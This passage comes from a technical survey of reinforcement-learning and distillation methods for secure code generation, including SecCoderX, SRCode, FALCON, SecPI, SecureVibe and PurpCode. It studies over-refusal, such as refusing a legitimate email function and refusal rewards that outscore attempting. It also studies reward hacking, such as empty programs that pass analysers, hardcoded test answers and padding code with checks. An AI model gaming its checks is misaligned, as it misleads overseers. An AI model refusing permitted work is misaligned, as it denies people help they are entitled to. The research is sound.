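The last row of the table shows a weakness in the formula. Wu and colleagues chose the length limits to allow for fixes that add checks, but 50% leaves little room in a short function. Adding four lines of validation to a six-line function makes it 67% longer, and the secure result then scores worse than an empty answer. Keeping the original structure lowers the score further, because r_ast multiplies a negative number. At a similarity of 0.2, the overlong answer would score −3.8 instead of −6.2.

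### SecCoderX against its starting models

Wu and colleagues trained three models and compared each with its untrained version. The scores are Effective Safety Rates, which give partial credit for secure code that partly works:

| Model | CyberSecEval | CWEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 20.96% → 25.81% | 18.96% → 18.07% | 19.96% → 21.94% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.49% → 29.50% | 30.39% → 34.31% | 28.44% → 31.91% |
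| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31.98% → 37.32% | 32.91% → 34.31% | 32.45% → 35.82% |

The paper's headline improvement of about 10% is relative, and the average gains are 2.0, 3.5 and 3.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement for Code Llama and the larger Qwen model came on CyberSecEval, where a language model graded how well the code worked. On CWEval, which runs real tests, Code Llama got slightly worse, and the larger Qwen model's gain amounted to fewer than two of the 119 tasks.

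The models kept their general coding ability, even though SecCoderX uses no general coding data. On extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, pass@1 rose by 2.3 to 4.6 points for all three models, while pass@10 rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in three. One would expect this pattern if training mostly made the models' better answers more frequent, without adding much to what they could do.

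The team also removed one part of the reward at a time and retrained the larger Qwen model:

| Part removed | Secure code | Working code | Effective Safety Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's verdict | −5.95 | +3.38 | −2.61 |
| Length | −5.73 | +0.82 | −2.30 |
| Tree similarity | +1.97 | −5.55 | +0.54 |
| Format | +1.39 | −1.67 | +0.61 |

The figures are changes in percentage points from the full method. The detector's verdict clearly contributes, since removing it eliminates most of the 3.4-point gain. Wu and colleagues describe tree similarity as an anchor that keeps the code working, and functionality did fall without it. But removing either tree similarity or the format term slightly raised the Effective Safety Rate. These increases are too small to show that removing either part helps, but they give little support to the claim that the full formula strikes the best balance.

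Removing the tree-similarity reward lowered the CyberSecEval score from 37.32% to 35.68% but raised the CWEval score from 34.31% to 37.03%. CWEval is the better guide because it executes tests. A secure solution may need a different structure from the original code, and a reward for similarity would then discourage the model from writing it.

### SRCode's rewards for individual tokens

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a 200-token function is secure because of one condition, training reinforces the variable names and comments as strongly as the condition. SafeCoder and LPO dealt with this problem in paired data by using masks, but a newly sampled answer has no counterpart to compare it with.

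SRCode, the method that Quan and colleagues developed, has a teacher model mark the tokens that make an answer secure. The teacher is a 480-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder. Each token's reward is

r(t) = r_orig(t) + r⁺(t) + r⁻(t)

The first term comes from an ordinary reward model. The second is 0.2 for a token that the teacher marks as part of a secure pattern and 0 for any other. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, r⁻ spreads a penalty evenly over the whole answer. Quan and colleagues spread the penalty because many flaws are omissions, such as a missing check, that can't be traced to a particular token. Training uses PPO, whose second network can estimate a separate advantage for each token.

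Before this stage, the team fine-tuned the model to detect and repair vulnerabilities. They took the examples from PrimeVul, a collection of C and C++ flaws, and had DeepSeek R1 write the repairs. Results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B show what each stage added:

| Training | CWEval joint score (C/C++) | CodeLMSec secure | CyberSecEval secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% | 61.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.7% | 85.9% | 68.8% |
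| Fine-tuning, then ordinary PPO | 30.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| PPO with token rewards, no fine-tuning | 34.6% | 86.7% | 67.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% | 74.8% |

Ordinary PPO made the fine-tuned model slightly worse on all three tests, while PPO with token rewards improved it on all three. However, the joint scores are based on few tasks. CWEval has 52 tasks in C and C++, and the scores in the table match 15, 17, 16, 18 and 20 successes. So the drop after ordinary PPO amounts to one task, and the full method's gain over fine-tuning alone amounts to three. The consistent direction of the changes across benchmarks is better evidence than any single difference.

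Two other models also improved on the C and C++ tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 25.0% to 32.7% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 21.2% to 23.1%. Scores on tests of general coding ability stayed level or rose.

One task illustrates how token rewards may change a model's code. The model had to write code that would read an array index from text and return −1 if the index was invalid. The instructions forbade ending the program. After ordinary PPO, the model's code checked the index correctly but printed an error and called `exit()`, which would let an attacker shut down the program with bad input. After SRCode training, its code made the same check and returned −1. Quan and colleagues argue that a single reward for the whole answer teaches the model a crude template, in this case stopping whenever something looks wrong. This example is consistent with that explanation but can't prove it.

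### Rewards from executed counterexamples

FALCON, which Le and colleagues published in October 2026, judges code using evidence from running it instead of opinions about it. A model acting as attacker writes short scripts, called probes, that call the new code with hostile input or in a rigged environment. To test for path traversal, for example, a probe can plant a file containing a unique marker outside the permitted folder and then request it. If the marker comes back, the attack has worked. The probe, the trace and the rule that the program broke together form a counterexample to the claim that the code is secure.

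The attacker never specifies the correct result. A separate verifier checks the trace for crashes, then applies 21 fixed rules to look for signs of a successful attack. During code repair after training, a language model judges any trace that the rules can't settle. Le and colleagues leave this judge out of the training reward because repeated false alarms could push the model being trained towards overcautious code that works less well.

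A probe can also produce false evidence, for example by replacing the function it is supposed to attack, or by opening the secret file itself and reporting a leak. FALCON rejects such probes by inspecting each script before it runs and checking afterwards that the target code caused the reported event. In a separate test of coding agents, these checks rejected 11.4% of 24,515 probes.

Le and colleagues trained with GRPO and gave equal weight to unit tests and security. The security score is 0 if a probe demonstrably succeeds and 1 otherwise, even when the probes yield no usable evidence. To save time, they had Qwen3-8B write one fixed set of probes for each of 655 training tasks from SecCodePLT+.

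The team compared FALCON with REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM, keeping the rest of the training the same and running each setting three times. They tested the models on 164 other tasks from the same dataset, using functional and safety tests that no reward had used:

| Security reward | Joint score, 3B model | Joint score, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyser | 38.75% | 57.13% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.46% | 54.50% |
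| REAL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.01% | 56.89% |
| FALCON | 49.27% | 68.70% |
| FALCON and REAL's analyser | 57.25% | 70.87% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 51.95% | 77.26% |

FALCON beat both alternatives by more than ten points at each size. Combining the analyser with the learned detector did no better than the analyser alone, but adding FALCON to either one improved the result considerably. One explanation is that FALCON catches successful attacks that the other two miss, while they penalise suspicious code that FALCON's probes fail to break.

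This conflicts with an earlier result from Yao and colleagues, who found safety tests much worse than their analyser as a reward, with a joint score of 31.7% against 61.6% for the 7B model. But they used that same analyser to grade the comparison. Le and colleagues graded with executed tests, which may favour a reward that also runs the code. Their result is still more persuasive because it rests on executed tests rather than an analyser's alarms.

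The test tasks came from the same dataset as the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit carries over to other kinds of project. The benefit also depends on how well the attacker finds flaws. When Le and colleagues tested attackers on CWEval code, asking for five to ten probes per task, GPT-5.4 exposed a violation in 36.1% of tasks and the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 16.8%. A small attacker like the one used in training may miss many flaws, and the model would then receive full security marks for flawed code.

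### How a model games each reward

A model games a reward when it raises its score without improving what the developer wanted to measure. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so this can happen without any intention to cheat.

When the only reward is an analyser's approval, a model can earn it most easily by writing code that does nothing. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues saw a model learn to write empty programs or just comments. Functional tests expose this behaviour. Training their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on the analyser's score alone raised its share of alarm-free code on SecCodePLT+ from 36.0% to 92.7% but lowered its share of working programs from 12.8% to 7.3%.

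Adding unit tests to the reward rules out empty code, but the model can still write working code with a flaw the analyser misses. This failure is harder to notice because both parts of the training score look good. In Le and colleagues' runs with the 3B model, the reward from REAL's analyser kept rising while the joint score on the held-out tests eventually fell. SecCodePRM produced the same pattern. A learned detector has no written list of rules to inspect, so the flaws it misses are harder to predict than those an analyser misses.

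A model can pass unit tests without solving the problem. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) describes earlier work on models that write the expected answers to known tests directly into their code. Tests with new inputs reveal this, as long as the model has never trained on them.

SecCoderX's reward for resembling a reference can favor code that has the right structure but does the wrong thing. Because the tree comparison ignores names, a function that returns the wrong variable can match the reference perfectly. If training encouraged such code, functionality scores on security tasks should fall. On CWEval, they did fall after training for both Qwen models, by 2.6 and 4.1 points. The drop is consistent with models exploiting the reward, but security fixes that accidentally break the program would have the same effect. The reference itself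 may also contain a bug, which the reward would help preserve.

SRCode gives a reward of 0.2 for every token that the teacher marks as secure, so a model could collect extra reward by repeating unnecessary checks. Developers could watch for this by tracking the number of marked tokens per program. If that number rises while the joint score stays flat, the model is probably padding its code.

Because FALCON's probes are fixed, the model could earn full security marks without removing the underlying flaw, either by blocking those particular inputs or by restructuring its code so that the probes no longer reach the flaw. Le and colleagues acknowledge that reusing probes may encourage this kind of specialisation. Attacking the trained model's code with newly written probes would test for it.

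The same gap between apparent and real progress can appear without any training. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its CWEval answers over five rounds, using feedback from one judge at a time:

| Source of feedback | Change in code the judge passes | Change in joint score |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 points | 0 |
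| Tests written by a model, with expected results | +11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The last two judges indicated clear progress when there was none. This experiment requires few resources and can be run before training, and a judge that fails it is unlikely to make a good reward.

As with preference training, the developer can track the joint score and go back to an earlier saved version of the model if the score falls, but the reward must not use the tests that produce that score. Using those tests to choose a version inflates its score on them, so the final measurement needs a different set of tasks.

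## Teaching the model to plan for security before it writes

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. They could use the trace to consider how an attacker might abuse the code, but they often don't. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, on the tasks in CWEval, all of which carry a security risk. Only 45.5% of the model's traces contained any word from a broad list of security terms such as "attack" and "escape". On average, the traces mentioned 14.5% of the weaknesses the tasks were designed to test.

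With a prompt to list possible weaknesses first, those figures rose to 99.8% and 39.5%, and the joint score for secure, working code rose from 48.2% to 60.7%. QwQ therefore already had much of the necessary knowledge, and training might only need to make it use that knowledge without such a prompt.

### Security reminders in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt saying that the code must be secure. Wang, Mündler and colleagues show how this can fail on a task much like the welcome page. Given a general reminder, QwQ addressed security in its reasoning, but its code only stripped the spaces around the visitor's name, so a script in the name would still have run.

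Across CWEval, the reminder raised QwQ's joint score to 54.1% but lowered the score of another reasoning model, Qwen 32B-D, from 46.9% to 41.8%. On BaxBench, it changed joint scores by at most half a point for the four open models tested. It can also make models worse at ordinary programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with no security element, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 73.1% to 69.0% with the reminder, and o3 lost six or seven points.

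Large projects show the same conflict. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark for "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and accept an agent's code with little review. Its 186 tasks come from real Python projects that average 236,000 lines. For each task, the researchers found a commit that fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version just before it and removed the vulnerable feature. The agent must write the feature again from a description that doesn't mention the security problem. The researchers kept a task only if the old version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the fixed version passed both.

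One task is to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. The secure version does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every reply takes about the same time. An agent's version returned immediately in that case, which would let an attacker discover valid usernames by timing the replies.

Zhao and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet in an agent framework called SWE-agent with three prompts:

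| Security guidance in the prompt | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first picks the likely CWE types | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the actual CWE type | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Having the agent pick the CWE types first added five secure solutions but lost 13 working ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrated on security and neglected other requirements. It picked 7.2 types per task on average, although a typical task has only one, and it still missed at least a third of the correct ones. Telling the agent the correct type added only six secure solutions, so its difficulty goes beyond identifying the type.

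Newer agents write working code much more often, but most of it still fails the security tests. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League*, a security company's own run of the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor coding tool produced working code 84.4% of the time, but code that both worked and passed the security tests only 7.8% of the time. Hyrax (2026), another software vendor, reported that the best joint score on Endor Labs' leaderboard by June 2026 was 24.0%, for Cursor with GPT-5.5. Endor Labs also found that agents with access to the web and the project's history often looked up the published fix, so scores from runs that allow this are inflated.

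### SecPI: turning a prompt into a habit

SecPI, released in April 2026, trains a model to do the guided analysis by default. Wang, Mündler and colleagues started with a tenth of KodCode, a public collection of about 487,000 synthetic programming problems. A language model then selected the 1,327 problems whose solutions could plausibly contain a security weakness. All were in Python, and most were easy. The most common risks were runaway recursion and path traversal.

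DeepSeek R1 then answered each problem once. Its guiding prompt contained instructions to identify possible CWE types, write working code, and then make sure that the code had none of those weaknesses and still worked. The prompt did not list the weaknesses that applied.

Finally, the team fine-tuned the target model on R1's traces and programs but left out the guiding prompt. For a problem x and guiding prompt g, the teacher samples a trace r and a program y, and the student minimises the usual loss without g:

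(r, y) ~ P_teacher(r, y | g, x)

L = −log P_student(r, y | x)

The student can lower this loss only by producing the security analysis in response to the problem itself. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) describes the general technique, context distillation, as moving prompted behaviour into the model's parameters. The whole procedure cost less than $100 for a 32-billion-parameter model, with about half of that spent on the traces. Wang, Mündler and colleagues leave rejecting poor traces to future work, so the student may also have learned from some flawed solutions.

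In one case after training, QwQ had to write the welcome message in C. Its trace began with how much memory the message needed, then returned to the task description, which meant the message would appear on a web page. The trace then listed cross-site scripting as a risk, and the code escaped all five special characters.

### What SecPI gained and what it cost

The joint scores on CWEval allow a comparison between prompting and training. The three models marked D had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's output:

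| Model | Plain prompt | Reminder | Guiding prompt | SecPI training, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 54.1% | 60.7% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 37.1% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 49.2% |

The original models rarely produced a working application on BaxBench, so the team first trained all four on tasks in the same format. From that baseline, SecPI raised QwQ's joint score from 18.4% to 22.0% and the other three models' scores by 1.6 to 2.0 points.

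After SecPI training, the models produced working code less often on these security tasks. Dividing the joint score by the secure share of working programs gives the approximate share of programs that worked. For QwQ on CWEval, that share fell from 84% (48.2/0.575) to 71% (62.2/0.875). For the other three models, it fell by roughly 5 to 11 points. The joint scores still rose because a much larger share of the working programs was secure.

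The effect on ordinary programming varied by model. On LiveCodeBench, QwQ fell from 59.4% to 52.6% and Qwen 14B-D from 52.0% to 45.0%, while the other two models gained about two points each. Wang, Mündler and colleagues call the impact slight, but they criticize prompting for causing a similar loss of about seven points in o3.

For QwQ, the guiding prompt alone produced most of the CWEval gain and left the LiveCodeBench score unchanged. A developer who controls the model's system prompt should therefore try such a prompt before paying for training. The case for training is stronger for the two Qwen models, which gained four to six points more from training than from the prompt. It is also stronger on BaxBench, where the guiding prompt did not improve QwQ's score.

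### Why naming the weakness made training worse

Wang, Mündler and colleagues also tried a guiding prompt that named the exact CWE types for each task. This prompt worked best on QwQ before training, but training on the traces it produced worked much less well than training on traces from the general prompt. Because the prompt named the weaknesses, the teacher treated avoiding them as a requirement and didn't search for them. The student learned to skip the search too, but the prompts it receives after training don't name the weaknesses.

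Training also made QwQ's code more secure when the problems had little to do with security. After training on KodCode problems that the filter had classified as irrelevant to security, QwQ reached a joint score of 55.8%, and 83.4% of its working programs were secure, compared with 87.5% after the normal training. Most of the improvement in security therefore came from practising the analysis, even on problems with few risks to find. Training on self-contained competition problems gave a joint score of only 45.9%, lower than the untrained model's. The researchers suspect that for such problems the teacher mostly lists risks that do not exist.

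Training QwQ on its own guided traces also raised its joint score, to 56.8%. The gain was more than half as large as with R1's traces, and its LiveCodeBench score fell by 3.6 points instead of 6.8.

### Transfer to other languages and weaknesses

Since SecPI's training problems are all in Python, CWEval's tasks in C, C++, Go and JavaScript test whether the habit carries over. The changes, in percentage points, were:

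| Model | Joint score, all languages | Joint score, without Python | Secure share of working code, without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +14.0 | +31.0 |
| Qwen 32B-D | +7.2 | +5.3 | +19.2 |
| Qwen 14B-D | +7.5 | +6.1 | +23.7 |
| Llama 70B-D | +8.4 | +4.5 | +18.5 |

QwQ gained as much in the other languages as it did overall. The remaining models gained less in those languages than overall, so they must have improved more in Python, most clearly Llama.

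A second experiment tested transfer between weakness types. The team sorted CWE types into an injection group, where untrusted input reaches something that interprets it, and a memory-safety group, which includes out-of-bounds access, integer overflow and excessive memory use. They trained QwQ on problems that involved only one group and tested it on CWEval tasks from the other.

Security improved whether the model was trained on injection and tested on memory safety or the reverse, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. After training on injection, the paper reports a joint score (the share of all programs that both work and are secure) of 73.3% on memory-safety tasks, up 8.9 points, with 51.3% of working programs secure, up 26.0 points. After training on memory safety, the corresponding figures on injection tasks are 89.3% (up 24.8) and 68.8% (up 39.3). These figures can't be right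 as labelled, because the joint score can't exceed the secure share of working programs. The labels may be swapped, although the abstract gives a joint gain of 9.9 points after training on injection, close to the 8.9 in the table.

All four changes are positive, which is consistent with the result from training on irrelevant problems. Python exercises about memory use can't teach a model to escape text in a web page, but they can teach it to check for what might go wrong and then apply what it had already learned about web pages. If that is the explanation, SecPI should help little with weaknesses that the model hadn't already learned about. The test covered only QwQ and two broad groups of weaknesses, a small sample of the catalogue.

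### How secure and insecure agents differ

An agent working in a large project has to find the relevant code, edit several files and decide what to test, so it has more chances to overlook a risk. *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the weaker Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks where both had produced working code, to find the behaviour that separates secure runs from insecure ones.

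GPT-5.6 Sol labeled each run for security planning (identifying a risk and intending to deal with it), security coding (adding a protection) and security testing (checking a security property). A further pass used the project's real fix to decide whether each action addressed the right flaw. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden risk.

Among 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, security planning, coding and testing all correlated with passing the security tests when they addressed the right flaw. The correlations were 0.285 for planning, 0.469 for coding and 0.199 for testing. The high figure for coding is unsurprising, since the security tests mostly check whether the code has the right protection. When the researchers counted any security activity, regardless of which flaw it addressed, the correlations were −0.116 for coding and −0.194 for testing.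 Agents may do more security work on harder tasks, so these negative correlations don't mean that testing causes harm. But they do suggest that rewarding a model for merely mentioning or testing security would be a poor way to train it.

### SecureVibe's four training tasks

SecureVibe first fine-tunes Qwen 3.5 35B on four kinds of example:

- In functionality-focused coding, the agent implements a feature from an ordinary description.
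- In security-focused coding, the prompt also gives the relevant CWE type or a description of the vulnerability.
- In security planning, the agent reads the description and picks the relevant weaknesses from a list.
- In security testing, the agent writes a test that the secure version passes and the vulnerable version fails.

A larger open model, MiniMax M2.7, produced the examples, and the team kept only successful ones. The tasks came from AutoBaxBench, an automatically generated counterpart of BaxBench, and PatchEval-Gen, which Wang, Peng and colleagues built in the same way as SusVibes. The final set has 1,648 examples, but only 95 are for planning and 110 for testing.

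To see whether those 205 examples mattered, the team trained another copy on 1,670 coding examples without them. On tasks held out from fine-tuning, the joint scores were:

| Training | PatchEval-Gen | AutoBaxBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Coding examples only | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| All four tasks | 12.7% | 32.2% |

Planning and testing examples helped on both benchmarks, but on existing projects the fine-tuned model was still no better than the original. The security-focused examples name the weakness. Naming it had spoiled SecPI's traces, but in SecureVibe the student sees the same information in its prompt, and the planning task teaches it to find the weakness when it isn't named.

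### A graded reward and its blind spot

The second stage has two versions. The first uses GRPO, which compares several runs at the same task, with this reward:

| Result of the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change submitted | −1 |
| Change can't be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| Functional tests fail | −0.5 |
| Functional tests pass, security tests fail | 0.5 |
| Both pass | 1 |

As with SecCoderX, a group that contains no secure answer can still reinforce insecure code. If four of eight runs work but are insecure and the other four fail, each insecure run gets an advantage of +1. SecureVibe discards groups in which every reward is the same or none is positive, but it keeps this group because the working but insecure runs each earn 0.5. The graded reward can therefore teach an agent to complete a feature it finds difficult, but not to write secure code for a task it never solves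 securely.

### Self-distillation with hints

The other version was designed for that situation. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. Here the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, and the student writes the text that both of them score. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the arrangement in general terms, with a hint that only the teacher receives and only during training. SecureVibe's loss is

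L = E[∑ₜ D(π_θ(· | x̃, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

The student receives the ordinary request x and generates the run y. The teacher receives x̃, the same request plus security instructions and hints. D measures how far apart their next-token probabilities are, and E is the average over runs. Training adjusts only the student's side.

Suppose that, where the welcome page's code inserts the visitor's name, the student gives the unsafe `name` a probability of 0.9 and `escape` 0.1, while the hinted copy gives `name` 0.2 and `escape` 0.8. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as D, the loss at this token is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. Where the hint makes no difference, the loss is zero. The training signal therefore concentrates on security-relevant choices, as it does with SafeCoder's masks, but this method doesn't need a second program for comparison. Every run provides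 a signal, including runs that fail.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had access to the security tests, wrote hints at four levels of detail. The first level gives only the weakness category. The second adds the property that must hold, the third adds a way to check it, and the fourth adds concrete attack inputs and the expected secure response. The category alone barely improved the security of the model's code, as Zhao and colleagues had found on SusVibes, but the fourth level improved it considerably. The training runs combined fourth-level hints with the graded reward, so they measure the effect of adding hints to a reward, not the effect of hints alone.

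Detailed hints can make a model worse. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes experiments in which the same extra information harmed reasoning models and helped instruction-tuned ones. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) mentions one explanation from earlier work, that a well-informed teacher stops expressing uncertainty and the student learns to do the same. SecPI's failure with named weaknesses looks similar. SecureVibe may have avoided it because the student does its own searching and writes the traces, while the teacher only rescores the tokens, but nobody has tested this explanation.

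### SecureVibe's results

Wang, Peng and colleagues evaluated the trained agents on SusVibes and BaxBench, and on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues and no security focus. They blocked agents from retrieving the original fixes on SusVibes. The two benchmarks with complete figures for working code show different patterns:

| Training | BaxBench, works | SWE-bench Verified, solved |
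|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 60.9% |
| Four tasks | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Four tasks, then reward | 41.1% | 63.4% |
| Four tasks, then reward and hints | 38.3% | 64.7% |

The reward version did best on BaxBench, raising the joint score by 6.9 points over the original model. It also raised the share of working code on SusVibes by 13.6 points, but the hint version had the best joint score on that benchmark.

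The improvement on SWE-bench Verified came from the first stage. The security content may not have caused it, because the training examples were successful runs by MiniMax M2.7, which scores 73.8% on that benchmark. Training a copy of the model on equally successful runs without security content would show whether the security content contributed.

On the tasks held out from fine-tuning, hints reduced the share of working code from the fine-tuned model's 62.0% to 60.0% on PatchEval-Gen and from 47.7% to 46.8% on AutoBaxBench, while the joint scores rose by 2.7 and 0.7 points. The losses are within the variation between runs, though the researchers attribute them to the same excessive focus on security that Zhao and colleagues saw with prompts. The gains in joint scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the second stage apparently trained on these same tasks (100 and 420, respectively).

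The tests on CWE types absent from the training data are more informative:

| Training | SusVibes, works | SusVibes, joint | BaxBench, works | BaxBench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 7.7% | 31.4% | 10.7% |
| Four tasks | 30.8% | 12.8% | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Four tasks, then reward | 33.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Four tasks, then reward and hints | 38.5% | 19.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |

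On the 78 SusVibes tasks, the hint version raised the number of secure, working solutions from 6 to 15. Much of this gain came from writing more working code, but the share of working solutions that were secure also rose, from 37.5% to 50%. On the 140 BaxBench tasks, that share stayed at 34% with hints, so the whole gain came from writing more working code. The reward version raised the share to 45%.

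### When a reward is enough

The difference between the benchmarks matches how often the agent succeeded during training. About 30% of the reward version's runs on AutoBaxBench passed both kinds of test, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen. If each run had an independent 15% chance, 27% of groups of eight would contain no secure success, compared with 6% at a 30% chance. The real figures are probably higher because successes cluster on the easier tasks.

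Individual weaknesses follow the same pattern. On BaxBench, the reward version improved more on SQL injection, cross-site scripting and access control, for which training had produced more successful runs. The hint version did better on path traversal, where the hints were unusually specific, and on unsafe file uploads, for which the reward version had no successful training runs.

An average success rate can hide such gaps. Before choosing a method, a developer can have the fine-tuned model attempt each training task several times and count the secure successes for each weakness. A reward should suffice where only some attempts succeed, while hints are worth the extra work where none do. That work includes writing an accurate description of the attack for every task. No study has established a success rate at which to switch. The evidence also comes from only two training benchmarks, so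 differences in the tasks or the hints could explain part of the pattern.

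## Teaching the model to decline malicious requests but not ordinary ones

Training a model to write secure code can make it more likely to help with attacks. *PurpCode* applied ProSec, a preference-training method from Xu and colleagues, to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. The model then wrote more secure code, but its share of safe responses to 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks fell from 99.1% to 82.5%. The preferred answer in every ProSec pair is a program, so the pairs include no cases where declining was right.

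### One script, two purposes

Many scripts are useful to both honest and malicious users, like the file-encrypting routine that backup tools and ransomware share. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a script that copies a Documents folder to a remote server without common antivirus software noticing. An administrator might copy files this way to back up staff laptops, but the wish to avoid antivirus software suggests theft, even though the user claims to be a security researcher. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B originally wrote the script, but it declined after being trained on refusals.

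Without the antivirus clause, the request could have come from either the administrator or the intruder. Refusing it would then inconvenience many honest users and barely slow down a thief, since file-copying code is easy to find.

Inline completion gives the model even less information about the programmer's purpose. The editor sends the code around the cursor and inserts the model's output, so the model cannot ask what the code is for or explain a refusal. A refusal written in prose would go into the file and cause a syntax error. The model can return nothing or continue with something harmless, but the programmer may take either for a poor suggestion. The refusal tests in PurpCode and MoCHA use conversations, so their results may not carry over to inline completion.

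### Refusing, helping in part or answering in full

Before collecting examples, a developer has to decide how the model should respond to each kind of request. Under PurpCode's written policy, a request is malicious if the code could enable an attack in most contexts, or if earlier turns have revealed a harmful purpose. The model should answer in full when it can do so safely. If only part of the request is unsafe, it should reject that part and help with the rest. Otherwise, it should refuse with a one-sentence explanation.

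The policy allows general explanations of security but forbids instructions for attacks, including how to identify vulnerabilities in code. It also forbids vulnerable code, even as a teaching example. Students and code reviewers have good reasons to ask for help identifying vulnerabilities and for examples of vulnerable code.

Partial help is also hard to apply consistently. In one of PurpCode's examples, a user asks for a Python function that sends an email and ignores security. The model refuses outright, although an email function with normal security would have met the legitimate need. In *AlquistCoder* (2025), Kobza, Černý and colleagues prefer to offer a secure alternative when someone asks for a vulnerable program. For "sensitive" requests, a category between benign and malicious, their model gives a short answer without detailed explanations. They reason that short answers are harder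 to misuse.

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) criticise the broad topic bans common in academic policies and commercial systems. Attackers can get around such bans by disguising a request or splitting it up, and the bans also block legitimate defenders. Linder and colleagues propose weighing the offensive risk of an answer against its defensive benefit. For the file-copying script, that would probably mean supplying the transfer code and leaving out the antivirus evasion.

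OpenAI moved towards partial answers with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its "safe completion" training is based on whether the answer is safe and helpful, rather than on sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. PurpCode adapts an earlier OpenAI method, deliberative alignment, to code. That method teaches a model written safety rules, then uses reinforcement learning to train it to apply them.

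### The Amazon Nova AI Challenge

PurpCode, MoCHA and AlquistCoder came out of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a university competition held in 2024–2025. Five teams built coding assistants, and five red teams used conversations of up to five turns to try to make the assistants produce vulnerable code or help with attacks. The developers had to keep their assistants useful as well as safe.

Each developer team had to use an 8-billion-parameter model supplied by the organisers, and could add smaller models totalling at most 800 million parameters. Teams could use static analysers to prepare training data, but not in the finished system. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign team that produced PurpCode and MoCHA came first among the developers, and the Czech Technical University team that produced AlquistCoder came second. At Virginia Tech, Zeng, Dabas and colleagues took a code model with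 no safety training and trained it for safety on synthetic instructions, expanding the data wherever they found failures.

### PurpCode's written rules and checked reasoning

PurpCode begins with rule learning, in which the model answers each training request eight times. Its long prompt contains the policy, a checklist for analysing the user's intent and notes on the weaknesses that code written for the request tends to have. For a request to load a YAML settings file, for example, the model should mention improper input validation (CWE-20) in its reasoning and choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`.

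Automatic checks then test the answers, and the team fine-tunes the model on one passing answer per request, with only a short reminder of the policy in the prompt. The checks depend on the type of request:

- Amazon's static analyser CodeGuru looks for vulnerabilities in code.
- A language model judges whether an answer contains harmful code or usable attack instructions.
- Unit tests check whether ordinary programs work.
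- A second language-model judge checks that harmless security questions receive an appropriate answer, not a refusal or something irrelevant.

The procedure resembles SecPI's, except that PurpCode's guiding prompt names the relevant weaknesses. SecPI's later experiments suggest that this can discourage a model from searching for weaknesses itself. PurpCode's next stage gives it practice without the notes, using GRPO and the same checks on a larger set of requests:

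| Type of request | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Code security | 12,000 | 78,000 |
| Malicious requests | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary coding | 8,000 | 46,000 |
| Security questions | 4,000 | 11,000 |

Malicious requests make up about 6% of the reinforcement-learning data, and ordinary coding and security questions make up 40%. The model receives no reward for refusing any of the ordinary questions.

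### Why a refusal earns 0.8

On the code-security requests, secure code earns a reward of 1, a refusal without code earns 0.8 and vulnerable code earns 0. The team added the intermediate reward after seeing that, with rewards of only 0 and 1, a model could learn that writing no code is always secure. Refusals still need some reward because the model has to refuse malicious coding tasks, and because a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

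A reward of 0.8 for refusing is still high. If the model writes secure code in a fraction p of its attempts, it earns p on average by attempting the task, so refusing earns more whenever p is below 0.8.

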